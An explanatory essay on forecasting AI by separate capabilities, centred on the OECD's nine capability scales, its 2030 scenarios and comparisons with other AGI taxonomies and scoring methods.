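# AI scenarios built from separate projections for language, problem solving, memory, vision and robotics

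## What it means to forecast AI one capability at a time

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) by capability means splitting "AI" into separate abilities, such as language, vision or handling objects, and estimating how far each will have advanced by some future year. The more familiar practice is to ask for a single date, usually the year in which AI will match people at nearly everything they can do, a point called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). A single date is easy to quote and compare, but it leaves out most of what a planner would want to know, because the abilities are advancing at very different speeds.

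AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose algorithms, an automatic test selects the best ones, and the cycle repeats. By 2025 it had produced new solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026).

After OpenAI released its top model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, a team from Stanford and Caltech used it to steer a humanoid robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung, in *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, reported that the robot threw away spoiled milk and found a person's pills in a drawer. The robot stood still between movements while the model worked out what to do, and the team has so far shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. In a separate test with two robot arms, Astra put a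 red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts and completed a harder task in 2 of 20.

Real homes are harder still. The robotics company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that it had excluded from their training, where they had to make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News notes in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that nobody has independently peer-reviewed them. Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday Robotics, said in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that many robots still do best in familiar rooms.

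If AGI means human level at everything, it arrives only when the slowest ability reaches that level. A tax office may want to know when software can assess a return, and a care home may want to know when a machine can clear a table. If both rely on a forecast for AGI, they get the same date, which is probably years after at least one of those abilities arrives.

The most fully developed alternative is the paper by Hobbs and colleagues at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Using information up to October 2025, they wrote scenarios, rather than forecasts, of where AI could stand in 2030 in each of nine categories of ability that OECD experts had already defined.

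### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast commits its author to a number, such as a 40% chance that household robots will be on general sale by 2030, or a median date of 2041. Later events count for or against the author, and over many forecasts one can check whether things given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. It need not carry a probability, and it normally belongs to a set of contrasting futures, so that a planner can test the same plan in each. A projection is somewhere between the two. It is a conditional statement of where the trend of the past few years will lead by, say, 2030 if it holds. Scenario writers routinely use projections without claiming that the trend will hold.

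Hobbs and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, also does not assess how likely each of its scenarios is.

The OECD started with a different approach. In March 2025 a co-chair of its Expert Group on AI Futures proposed a set of mutually exclusive scenarios and an assessment of how likely each one was, according to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025). The published paper left out the likelihoods because Hobbs and colleagues found them difficult to assign amid so much uncertainty, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict when particular capabilities would appear.

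A government may want scenarios without probabilities when it faces what GO-Science calls deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and collecting more data does not resolve it. GO-Science distinguishes this from risk, where probabilities can be calculated. On this view, a probability for AI in 2030 would be false precision, though forecasters who publish such probabilities would presumably disagree.

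Another reason seems stronger and doesn't depend on that dispute. The British government's choices will help shape AI's effects on Britain, so a forecast of those effects has to include a guess about what the government will do. That makes the forecast awkward for British officials to use when deciding what to do. GO-Science therefore leaves UK policy out of its scenarios, so that departments can add different policies and see how they fare.

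Scenarios also prompt people to work through a future they don't expect. An official who hears that one outcome is most likely may be tempted to plan only for that one.

### The method in five steps

Stripped down, the capability-by-capability method runs like this:

1. Choose the categories, meaning the kinds of ability to track separately.
2. Score today's best AI systems in each category.
3. Project each score to the target year, usually several times over, under slower and faster assumptions about progress.
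4. Combine the scores into capability profiles. A capability profile is the full set of scores that an AI system has, or that someone imagines it having, across all the categories.
5. Check the profiles against data and expert opinion, and revise them.

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them, so researchers can compare this year's systems with last year's and sometimes with people. Many benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers. This score is no longer useful for measuring progress once systems approach 100%, and it gives little idea of what a system could do in a working day.

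The task horizon avoids some of these problems. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A one-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may need only a few minutes. If the horizon's doubling time is six months, a one-hour horizon becomes four hours after a year and 16 hours after two. Over five years, small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the horizon.

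Each of the OECD's nine scales runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for performance that matches all aspects of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the levels rise in order of difficulty, with clear differences of kind between them. Each scale is therefore ordinal, which means it ranks the levels without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, because they don't show whether second place beat third by a second or an hour. Similarly, moving from level 2 to level 3 may take far more or far less work than moving from level 3 to level 4.

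Two stages of training help explain why some categories advance faster than others. In the first, pretraining, a system learns a broad range of abilities from a very large amount of data. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually follows. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, and reward the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Hobbs and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks best suited to this second stage, such as mathematics. For robots, no collection of recorded hand movements compares in size to the text on the internet, and the paper lists a shortage of good data among the main things holding them back.

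### Physical manipulation through the five steps

Physical manipulation, the handling of objects, is a useful category to follow because it involves familiar things, such as dishwashers. The OECD defines it as the ability to interact with objects in the environment, including the movements, the sight and touch that guide them, and the thinking needed to plan and adjust them. Acting as an autonomous agent in a natural environment is a separate category, robotic intelligence.

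The Stanford and Caltech robot shows roughly how robotic intelligence differs from manipulation. GPT-6 Astra chose among five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and decided what should happen and where. A gaming laptop then calculated how the arm should move. Deciding that the carton should go in the bin is mostly a matter of robotic intelligence, while getting the fingers around it is manipulation.

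The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* put the state of the art at level 2 as of November 2024. A typical level 2 system is a robotic arm in a tightly controlled factory. Elena Messina, who wrote the scale, found 11 benchmark tasks that reached one or more of the lower levels, but none that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. The OECD relies on expert judgement where tests are lacking.

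Hobbs and colleagues then gave manipulation a 2030 score in each of their four main scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Set beside the OECD's own examples of what a robot can do at each level, the scores look like this:

| Level | Typical task | Main 2030 scenario with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases | None |
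| 2 | Picking toy blocks off a table and putting them in a container | Progress stalls; progress slows |
| 3 | Setting a table for a meal | Progress continues |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Progress accelerates |
| 5 | Helping a person to dress | None |

The robotics scenarios for 2030 therefore range from tasks with toy blocks to tasks with a dishwasher. They are supplemented by trend data from a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, on which the best systems had a 50% task horizon of 1.8 minutes, doubling about every six months. The paper acknowledges that the tasks behind the trends don't correspond directly to the OECD's categories, and there is no formula for converting minutes into levels. The 3 in the table is a considered judgement about what continued progress would look like, and someone else could reasonably have chosen a different number.

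The score then joins the other eight in a profile. In the main version of the slowing scenario, AI reaches level 4 in language while manipulation stays at 2. There are also variants in which one or more categories run ahead of the rest or fall behind. "Simple Robots", a variant of the slowing scenario, raises manipulation and robotic intelligence to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged. In "Digital-Only AI", progress continues and problem solving reaches level 4, but manipulation is still at 2 in 2030.

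The case for variants dates from that March 2025 meeting. The first proposal had four levels, from a plateau to transformative advances, and several experts found it too linear. According to the OECD summary, they said that systems at any level could consist of "many different stacks of capabilities", and that their effects would depend heavily on which capabilities were in the stack. One expert questioned whether robotics belonged in the discussion of performance on specific tasks.

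To check the scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts, including the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and the OECD's expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The interviewees expected physical abilities to improve more slowly than language and structured reasoning. They attributed this to a shortage of data and the difficulty of connecting what a model has learnt to the physical world, though they still thought fast progress plausible. For AI as a whole, the levels they expected in 2030 fitted the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. In the table, those scenarios correspond to a 2 or a 3 for manipulation.

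### Who uses such scenarios, and for what

Governments are the main audience for these scenarios. GO-Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, and departments across the British government have used them since. It recommends the current set mainly for stress-testing, in which officials test a draft policy against each scenario to see where it stops working. Officials can also use scenarios to prepare contingency plans or to decide in advance which developments should count as an early warning.

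Scores by category make this kind of test more concrete than a single date for AGI would. Suppose a health ministry hopes that robots will ease a shortage of care workers by 2030. Helping a person to dress is one of the OECD's examples for level 5. Manipulation reaches that level in none of the four main scenarios, and only in the two variants that Hobbs and colleagues label speculative, AGI and superintelligence. Purpose-built machines might do better than the general score suggests, but a staffing plan that needs robots to dress people by 2030 assumes progress at the far end of the projected range.

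In a separate paper, the OECD compares AI's level in the nine categories with what each occupation requires, to gauge how AI may affect work, skills and education over the next five to ten years. Occupations with a smaller gap between the two are more exposed. *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, from Digital Watch, points out that the OECD does not offer this as a prediction of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology. The OECD wants the indicators to inform decisions about the curriculum, the role of teachers and what students should be able to do.

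All of these users have to add their own assumptions about how widely AI is used, because the OECD scenarios describe only what the best systems can do. The omission was deliberate, since experts at the 2025 meeting suggested settling the technical scenarios first and turning to deployment later. GO-Science instead treats capability as one of six uncertainties, alongside others such as adoption, security and worker displacement, and gives it a single five-point scale. A department that cares about robots would have to break that scale down itself, and GO-Science encourages policy teams to build more specific scenarios of this kind on top of its own.

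## How the capability categories are chosen

A forecast by category can only show differences between the categories it uses. If one score covers both recalling facts and learning from experience, the forecast cannot show recall improving quickly while learning stands still. The choice of categories therefore partly determines the result before any scoring or projecting begins.

Each of the nine OECD categories has several dimensions, which are the ways a task can be easier or harder. Hobbs and colleagues define the categories roughly as follows.

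| Category | The ability to... | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Language | understand, interpret and generate human language | meaning, grammar and tone; speech or text; number of languages; knowledge; reasoning; learning |
| Social interaction | read social cues and respond suitably, including in person and over time | embodiment; social memory; identity; communication; emotional skills; social perception; social problem solving |
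| Problem solving | reason in several steps with qualitative, quantitative and logical information | types of solution; range of alternatives; expert knowledge; formulating and interpreting a model |
| Creativity | produce valuable, new and surprising work on purpose, and judge its merit | value; novelty; adaptability; intentionality; self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | evaluate one's own reasoning and confidence, and pick out relevant information | critical thinking; confidence calibration; identifying relevant information |
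| Knowledge, learning and memory | structure information, acquire it, store it and retrieve it | kinds of knowledge; learning mechanisms; memory processes |
| Vision | interpret visual scenes under a wide range of conditions | variety of objects; variation in surroundings; learning; diversity of tasks |
| Physical manipulation | handle objects, including the sensing and planning this needs | type of movement; object characteristics; environment; time pressure |
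| Robotic intelligence | act as an autonomous agent in a natural environment | environment; task; abstraction; human interaction; uncertainty; ethics |

Embodiment means having a body. Confidence calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated system puts 70% confidence on each of a hundred answers, about seventy are correct. For a robot, abstraction is how loosely someone states the task, so "tidy the kitchen" leaves far more to work out than "put this cup on that shelf". Formulating a model means turning a messy everyday situation into a structured problem. The OECD finds that this step contains many of the hardest remaining challenges in problem solving.

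The OECD drafted a tenth indicator, consciousness, which it describes in the technical report on the indicators but left out of the set it released.

### Why the OECD started from human abilities

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks and ask which tasks a machine could do. The OECD objected to forecasting AI this way because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for a minister to follow. It also objected that most tasks draw on several abilities at once, and AI may be good at one and poor at another. Clearing a table, for example, takes vision, manipulation and some sense of whether the guest has finished eating, so predicting when robots will do it requires forecasts for those abilities.

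Benchmarks were another candidate, but the OECD objects that their scores mean little to non-specialists and that even AI researchers often can't say how the scores relate to performance in real situations. Benchmarks also go out of date, whereas human abilities barely change from one decade to the next, so a scale that ends at human level stays useful until AI passes that level.

Categories based on AI technique would have become outdated even faster. A forecaster who tracked symbolic planners, neural networks and search algorithms separately would have to start again whenever one technique replaced another. The OECD's scales apply to all of these techniques. Its social interaction scale, for instance, covers both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO, although they have quite different strengths.

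The OECD describes the nine indicators as derived from human psychology, though the list also draws substantially on AI research. The language scale is based on the range of applications that AI researchers work on, and robotic intelligence is not one of the standard broad abilities in psychology.

An earlier chapter for the same OECD project proposed a list closer to psychology. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen recommended the broad abilities that psychologists already use, such as reasoning, verbal knowledge and spatial ability. He proposed adding emotional intelligence and collaboration, which resemble the OECD's eventual category of social interaction. But he thought psychomotor ability, the control of one's own movements, might be less central to understanding machine intelligence,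 whereas the OECD gave physical manipulation its own category.

### Rival divisions

Kyllonen started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a widely used map of human mental abilities. It comes from factor analysis, in which psychologists give many people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at continuing number series also tend to be good at logic puzzles, but less so at vocabulary, the analysis suggests that the series and the puzzles draw on a shared ability. Carroll applied this method to 460 datasets from almost a century of research. The resulting map has a general ability at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and some 80 narrow ones at the bottom.

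Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, built their division directly on CHC. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Their ten domains are:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, meaning the solving of unfamiliar problems
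- working memory, which holds information while one uses it
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

One set of categories leaves out bodily skills because it is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this meant dropping six physical or sensory abilities from a standard Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) list of sixteen.

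A set of categories based on CHC can still include physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC, but it keeps five domains, four of them cognitive, and gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A disembodied system with perfect cognitive scores would therefore get 50%, whereas it could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

Google DeepMind's framework is broader. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science generally instead of following one theory. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and impulse control. It adds two composite faculties that combine the basic ones, problem solving and social cognition. It includes bodily skill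 only as part of generation, the ability to produce outputs, which groups motor movements with speech, text and computer control. That grouping would be poor for forecasting, because text and robot movements have advanced at such different speeds.

The category schemes also differ in where they place some abilities. The OECD gives creativity its own category. Burnell and colleagues don't treat it as a separate faculty, and say that their executive functions, memory and problem solving already cover many of the processes behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues test the rapid production of ideas, such as listing uses for a pencil, under memory retrieval. This grouping follows CHC, and Kyllonen reports that critics of CHC object to it because recalling a fact and having an idea seem to be different processes. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total, while Burnell and colleagues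 exclude it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. So two forecasters could agree about every AI system in 2030 and still publish profiles that look different.

A demand scale describes how much of an ability a task requires, instead of describing the system that attempts it. The OECD's metacognition scale is an example. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen defined its levels without referring to humans or AI. They then estimated how much metacognition each question in several existing benchmarks demanded, and compared those estimates with how language models performed. Zhou and colleagues apply demand scales much more widely in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025).

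A demand scale can show why a system failed. A benchmark question may be hard because it requires obscure knowledge, or because the system has to notice that some information is missing. The overall score combines these difficulties, while separate demand ratings can distinguish them. The idea can also apply to physical tasks. One of the examples for metacognition is a robot that encounters an unfamiliar door handle and has to look for instructions or try different ways of turning it.

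### What a forecaster needs from a division

Kyllonen wanted a list of abilities that was comprehensive but short, with little overlap and a clear link between each ability and its tests. He was thinking about how to assess AI, and forecasting adds the requirement that the categories work over time. For that purpose, a good division should pass three tests:

1. It covers what matters to the people who will use the forecast.
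2. Its parts can move separately, so that one could advance a long way while another stayed put.
3. Researchers can measure each part repeatedly and see how it changes.

A pair of categories fails the second test if an advance in one is by definition an advance in the other. Related categories can still pass. Progress in language may well help progress in manipulation, and vice versa, but the pair passes easily because AI has come much further in one than in the other.

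### Coverage

The OECD list has the best coverage. It is the only one of these divisions with separate categories for social interaction and handling objects, both of which a care home or school would need. A planner could see a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and still not know whether any machine could lift a cup.

The OECD has no category for hearing. Speech falls under language, but recognising by sound that an engine is about to fail has no obvious place. There is also no category for attention, which Burnell and colleagues count among the basic faculties. The OECD intends to add further capabilities.

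Burnell and colleagues also point out that no list of abilities covers a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Two systems could have identical ability profiles even if one took far greater risks. The OECD covers some propensities in the ethics dimension of its robotic intelligence scale, where a top-scoring robot refuses tasks that conflict with the law. This information is useful but odd to include in a measure of ability, and the scales for language and problem solving have no such dimension.

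### Overlap

The OECD list is weakest at separating capabilities that can advance independently, and language is probably the clearest example. Three of the six dimensions of language are the language-related aspects of knowledge, reasoning and learning. Reasoning is also the core of problem solving, and knowledge and learning have their own category.

If developers worked out how to make AI learn continually from use, the score for knowledge, learning and memory would be the obvious one to rise. Scores for language, vision and social interaction could rise too, because the highest level of language requires lifelong learning, vision has learning among its dimensions, and social interaction includes social memory. A reader who saw four categories improve might conclude that progress was broad, when a single breakthrough had been counted four times because the category definitions overlap.

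A missing ability in one category can also lower the score in another. The top of the OECD's social interaction scale involves meeting people in person, so a chatbot can't reach it however tactful it becomes. When the OECD explained its rating for GPT-4o, it listed the model's lack of a body as a weakness. A decade of slow progress in robotics would therefore hold down the social score even of software that doesn't need a robot.

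Robotic intelligence overlaps with the other eight categories because the OECD defines it as the co-ordination of the full range of human abilities, so its forecast can't be independent of theirs. It is still worth tracking because a machine may see, plan and grip well yet fail to combine these abilities in a real kitchen.

Burnell and colleagues show more clearly which categories depend on others by labelling problem solving and social cognition as composites of the basic faculties. The OECD could label robotic intelligence and social interaction the same way without changing any definitions. A forecaster would then project the basic categories first and check that the composites didn't get ahead of the basic faculties they depend on.

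Even a narrow category is hard to isolate. The OECD acknowledges that metacognition overlaps with other kinds of reasoning. In its example of a task with minimal metacognitive demands, a robot has to cook vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup, for guests who can't have lactose, and tell its owner how long this will take. Judging whether it can replace the cream may need little self-monitoring, but making the soup needs a good deal of vision and manipulation, so a robot could fail the task for reasons unrelated to metacognition.

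### One category, several abilities

The categories overlap, so one ability can appear in several of them. The "knowledge, learning and memory" category also combines abilities that have developed unevenly in AI systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues score these abilities separately, and their results show differences that a joint score can hide. They tested GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2025, and gave each domain a maximum of ten points. GPT-5 got 9 for general knowledge, 4 for retrieving what it had stored and 0 for storing anything new. For retrieval, it earned four of the six points for producing stored material quickly and none of the four for avoiding made-up answers. GPT-4, from 2023, had the same retrieval and storage scores, despite rapid progress in other areas between the two models.

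Newer systems may do better, but the difference between knowing and learning will still matter. An accountant's assistant that knows the whole tax code is useful on its first day, and it gets more useful every month if it also remembers how a client likes things done. If a forecast gives knowledge, learning and memory a single level for 2030, readers can't tell whether to expect an assistant that improves in this way.

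Hobbs and colleagues recognise the difference between storing knowledge and learning from use. They list memory and continual learning among the main uncertainties, and note that current systems mostly work around this with longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and with notes that they save and look up later. Developers might gradually improve these workarounds until they approximate real learning, or might find something better. But these points appear only in the discussion, because the category score can't reflect them. Splitting the category into stored knowledge and learning from use seems to me the most useful change the OECD could make to its list for forecasting.

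### Measurement over time

The evidence behind the categories varies widely. Language has thousands of tests. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and separately collected judgements on 32 component abilities. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, and few tests address the full complexity of social interaction. For knowledge, learning and memory, the OECD relies on analysing how systems are designed to infer what they could in principle store and learn.

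The OECD shares this problem with Burnell and colleagues, who see large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced their framework together with a public competition, launched by Google DeepMind, to build new tests. Dividing capabilities more finely may make the problem worse, because every new category needs its own tests.

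Forecasters cannot identify a trend from a single set of ratings, such as the OECD's from November 2024. The OECD planned to begin regular updates in early 2026. Even with several sets, the tests used to place AI on the scale can change, although the human abilities at the top of the scale stay fixed. Researchers make language tests harder as AI improves, and the OECD warns that the level a test corresponds to may then change.

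### Whether human categories fit machines

A more basic objection to basing the categories on human abilities is that factor analysis finds the abilities on which people differ. Nearly every adult can walk around a chair or remember meeting someone the day before, so these abilities do little to explain why one person outscores another, but a machine may still lack them.

When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, storing new memories was the only domain in which it scored zero. Kyllonen had suggested leaving memory out of a test of AI, partly because it had not been shown to predict educational outcomes in the way that reasoning and verbal knowledge do, and partly because technology reduces the need to memorise things. Those reasons were sensible for people, but a test that left memory out would have missed this weakness in GPT-5.

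Test scores may also reveal less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's. A vocabulary test is a useful guide to a person's general verbal ability, since people who know many words tend to read and write well too. Machines can have one skill without the others that usually accompany it in people. According to the OECD's assessment from late 2024, language models could take on problems stated in everyday language, a fairly advanced skill on its scale, but were unreliable on all but the simplest kinds of problem.

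Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to AI, and that AI systems will probably have processes that people lack. They therefore measure what a system can accomplish and ignore how it does so. The OECD similarly says that creativity may ultimately need different dimensions for machines.

Researchers could instead derive the categories from test results, by giving many AI systems many tests and running a factor analysis on the scores. *ADELE technical blog* cautions that the method's success with human intelligence doesn't automatically carry over to AI, because interpreting its results depends on certain preconditions. The method has limits even with people. Kyllonen quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson's remark that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". AI systems also keep changing. If developers adopt a new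 training method, abilities that rose together last year may no longer do so, and a forecast to 2030 needs categories that will still hold then.

The OECD defends its choice of categories mainly on practical grounds. Policy makers want to know how AI will affect jobs and schools, and they already describe both in terms of human abilities. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database, for example, has analysts rate more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities, from deductive reasoning to reaction time. If AI scores use similar terms, policy makers can compare them directly with these job ratings. Categories that describe AI accurately would be of little use to a labour ministry if they didn't also describe jobs.

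The comparison needs to specify which humans. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this kind of definition highly because it is so precise about its reference group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Some of the OECD's scales compare AI to average performance and others to experts, an inconsistency the OECD lists among the things it needs to fix. Until it does, the same level in two categories may describe quite different achievements.

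I find the practical defence convincing as a reason to report results in human categories, but it is a weaker reason to make projections in them. A category can be useful to a ministry even if the AI abilities within it don't improve together. A forecaster could instead project progress in continual learning, or the supply of robot training data, and then translate the result into the OECD's nine categories. This would take more work and the translation would rest on judgement, but it would keep the comparison with humans without assuming that AI progress follows human categories.

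## How AI systems are scored on each category

For each of its nine categories, the OECD asked specialists to describe five levels of performance and then judge which one AI had reached. The work took five years. Messina wrote the manipulation scale alone, and fourteen people wrote the social interaction scale. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report behind the scales, and another 25 reviewed them. The reviewers came from AI, psychology and education. Some judged whether the nine scales together omitted anything important, and others checked a single scale in their own field.

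### What the ratings rest on

Ideally, people and AI systems would take the same formal test at every level. Many abilities have no such test, so the OECD also used competitions and analyses of individual AI systems, and filled the remaining gaps with expert judgement. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but at the higher levels experts sometimes had to give estimates without solid measurements. This is a problem for forecasting because AI has yet to reach the higher levels.

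Vision has some of the best evidence. In a sample of 120 applications, half performed at level 2, many were at levels 1 or 3, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The sample wasn't random, because the applications were picked for doing their chosen task fairly well. Ratings of the 32 component abilities combined a reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT-4o. About a third of these abilities were rated at level 2. The OECD took both sets of ratings as evidence that level 3 was the highest at which vision systems performed robustly.

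For robotic intelligence, which has few benchmarks, the authors read the literature, held workshops and interviewed researchers until they had something like a consensus.

AI systems must perform accurately and consistently at a level to be scored at it. A single demonstration isn't enough, so vision did not score a 4 even though three vision applications reached that level. The OECD isn't precise about how much of the ability a system must have. Its overview of the scores requires "most aspects" of the ability described at a level, while its chapter on method says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level.

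The experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models reasoned poorly, hallucinated (stated invented facts as true) and couldn't learn as they went along, but the experts gave them a 3 because they met most of the other requirements. If the experts had read "all aspects" strictly, they would have given them a 2, and every projection for language would start one level lower.

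### Two ladders in full

On the metacognition scale, which rates the demands of tasks, an AI system reaches a level by reliably handling tasks at that level.

| Level | What the task demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognising familiar, mostly complete information, and either answering with confidence or quickly seeing that one can't | Adapting a soup recipe for guests who can't have lactose, and saying how long it will take |
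| 2 | Checking one's own understanding, changing approach when needed and making informed guesses where information is missing or ambiguous | Doing a customer's weekly shopping on a budget, replacing unavailable products and asking only when in doubt |
| 3 | Combining familiar and unfamiliar ideas, judging what one really knows and spotting details whose relevance isn't obvious | Working out how to use an unfamiliar door handle |
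| 4 | Actively steering one's own thinking through a complex, ambiguous problem in an unfamiliar field | Deciding whether some paperwork has all its attachments or whether to ask other people for them |
| 5 | Weighing goals, resources and skills over a long task that may affect other tasks, and deciding whether to delegate, improve one's own skills or give up | Finding a file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and emailing it to a colleague |

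The scale ranks the examples only by the self-monitoring they involve, so emailing a file ranks above cooking a soup, even though most people would find it easier. To email the file, the assistant has to decide how close a match is close enough, when to conclude that the file isn't there, and whether it can use the email system at all. But an assistant could complete this errand in a tidy folder without showing the long-term judgement that level 5 describes, so success on one example doesn't prove that AI has reached the level.

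On the manipulation scale, each level describes what a robot can do.

| Level | What the robot can handle | What still causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rigid, simply shaped objects in a well-organised space, moved along set paths with a wide margin of error | Almost any change in the surroundings |
| 2 | Various shapes and some pliable materials, placed at random within a set area with low to moderate clutter | Elastic or slippery materials, exact angles, tight spaces and sudden changes |
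| 3 | Moderate clutter, shiny or low-friction surfaces, and tasks that call for controlled force, if the robot has instructions | Quickly turning an object within the hand, and tight deadlines |
| 4 | Heavy clutter, partly hidden objects, soft objects and objects with moving parts, under tight time limits | Matching a person's efficiency; the robot may also need a person to confirm what it is doing |
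| 5 | Almost any object in any surroundings, with the speed and precision of a skilled person | Nothing that a skilled person could manage; the robot refuses tasks beyond its abilities |

Higher levels on this scale involve more clutter, materials that are more difficult to handle, greater precision and tighter time limits, but real robots may not improve at all of these together. A robot might be able to fold any garment but take twenty minutes to fold a shirt. Its skill with soft materials would suggest level 4, while its speed would fit level 2, where robots work without time constraints. The OECD has no formula for combining the two, so the experts would have to decide which mattered more.

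### The scores for November 2024

The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024, and the OECD published them on 3 June 2025. The reasons in this table come from both the OECD overview and its fuller account of each scale.

| Category | Score | Systems that set the score | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
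| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o had no body or sense of identity; AIBO was poor at solving social problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Programs that plan or check designs by formal logic | They needed problems stated in technical terms |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program | It didn't choose its own goals or judge its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The best language models | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging what they knew |
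| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | No gradual learning from the world, no awareness of gaps in their knowledge |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | No improvement from their own feedback, trouble with large changes in lighting or appearance |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in tightly controlled factories | Fragile or irregular objects, disordered spaces |
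| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

An AI system can be rated 2 and still outperform people. The logic programs in the problem-solving row plan logistics better than any person, but someone first has to translate the situation into terms the program can process. Level 3 requires AI to start from a description in everyday language. Language models could do this, but the experts considered them too brittle to deserve a 3. They thought the same of the preview version of o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, which came out shortly before they finished.

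For the physical categories and metacognition, moving from level 2 to level 3 largely requires coping with the unfamiliar, such as an oddly shaped object, a changed room or a new kind of problem. The categories already at level 3 mostly had other limitations. Language models did not learn during use, and vision systems did not improve from their own feedback. Creativity is the exception, because level 4 requires AI to adapt its work to the occasion, as someone does when writing a wedding speech about a particular couple.

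All nine scores are 2s and 3s, which the OECD explains is partly because of how it built the scales. It put developments that AI had already achieved on the lower levels and those still to come on the upper ones, so the state of the art in 2024 was bound to land near the middle. A category in which AI had almost caught up with people could get the same score as one in which it had barely started. Forecasters therefore can't learn much from the scores about which category was furthest ahead.

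Rounding also hides differences between categories. Language only just reached 3, while a few vision applications performed at 4, but the table scores both as 3. A forecaster who saw only the scores would assume that both needed the same amount of further progress.

### Why the levels can't be added or averaged

Each scale is ordinal, so the OECD could have numbered the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing the information they contain. But some common calculations would then give different answers.

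An average score for "AI overall" doesn't mean much, because the ranking of systems depends on which numbers are used to label the levels. Suppose system A scores 5 in language and 1 in manipulation, while system B scores 3 in both. With the OECD's labels of 1 to 5, both average 3. If the levels are instead labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, A averages 8.5 and B averages 4. With the labels 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which also keep the order, A averages 5 and B averages 7.

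Levels are also a poor measure of speed. If vision took three years to get from level 2 to level 3, it won't necessarily take another three to reach level 4. Comparing speeds across categories is even harder, because a one-level rise in language and a one-level rise in vision look the same on a chart, even if one took a decade of research and the other took a single product release. A forecaster can safely say that AI has reached a certain level, or that one category has moved up while another has not, but needs another measure, such as the task horizon, to describe pace.

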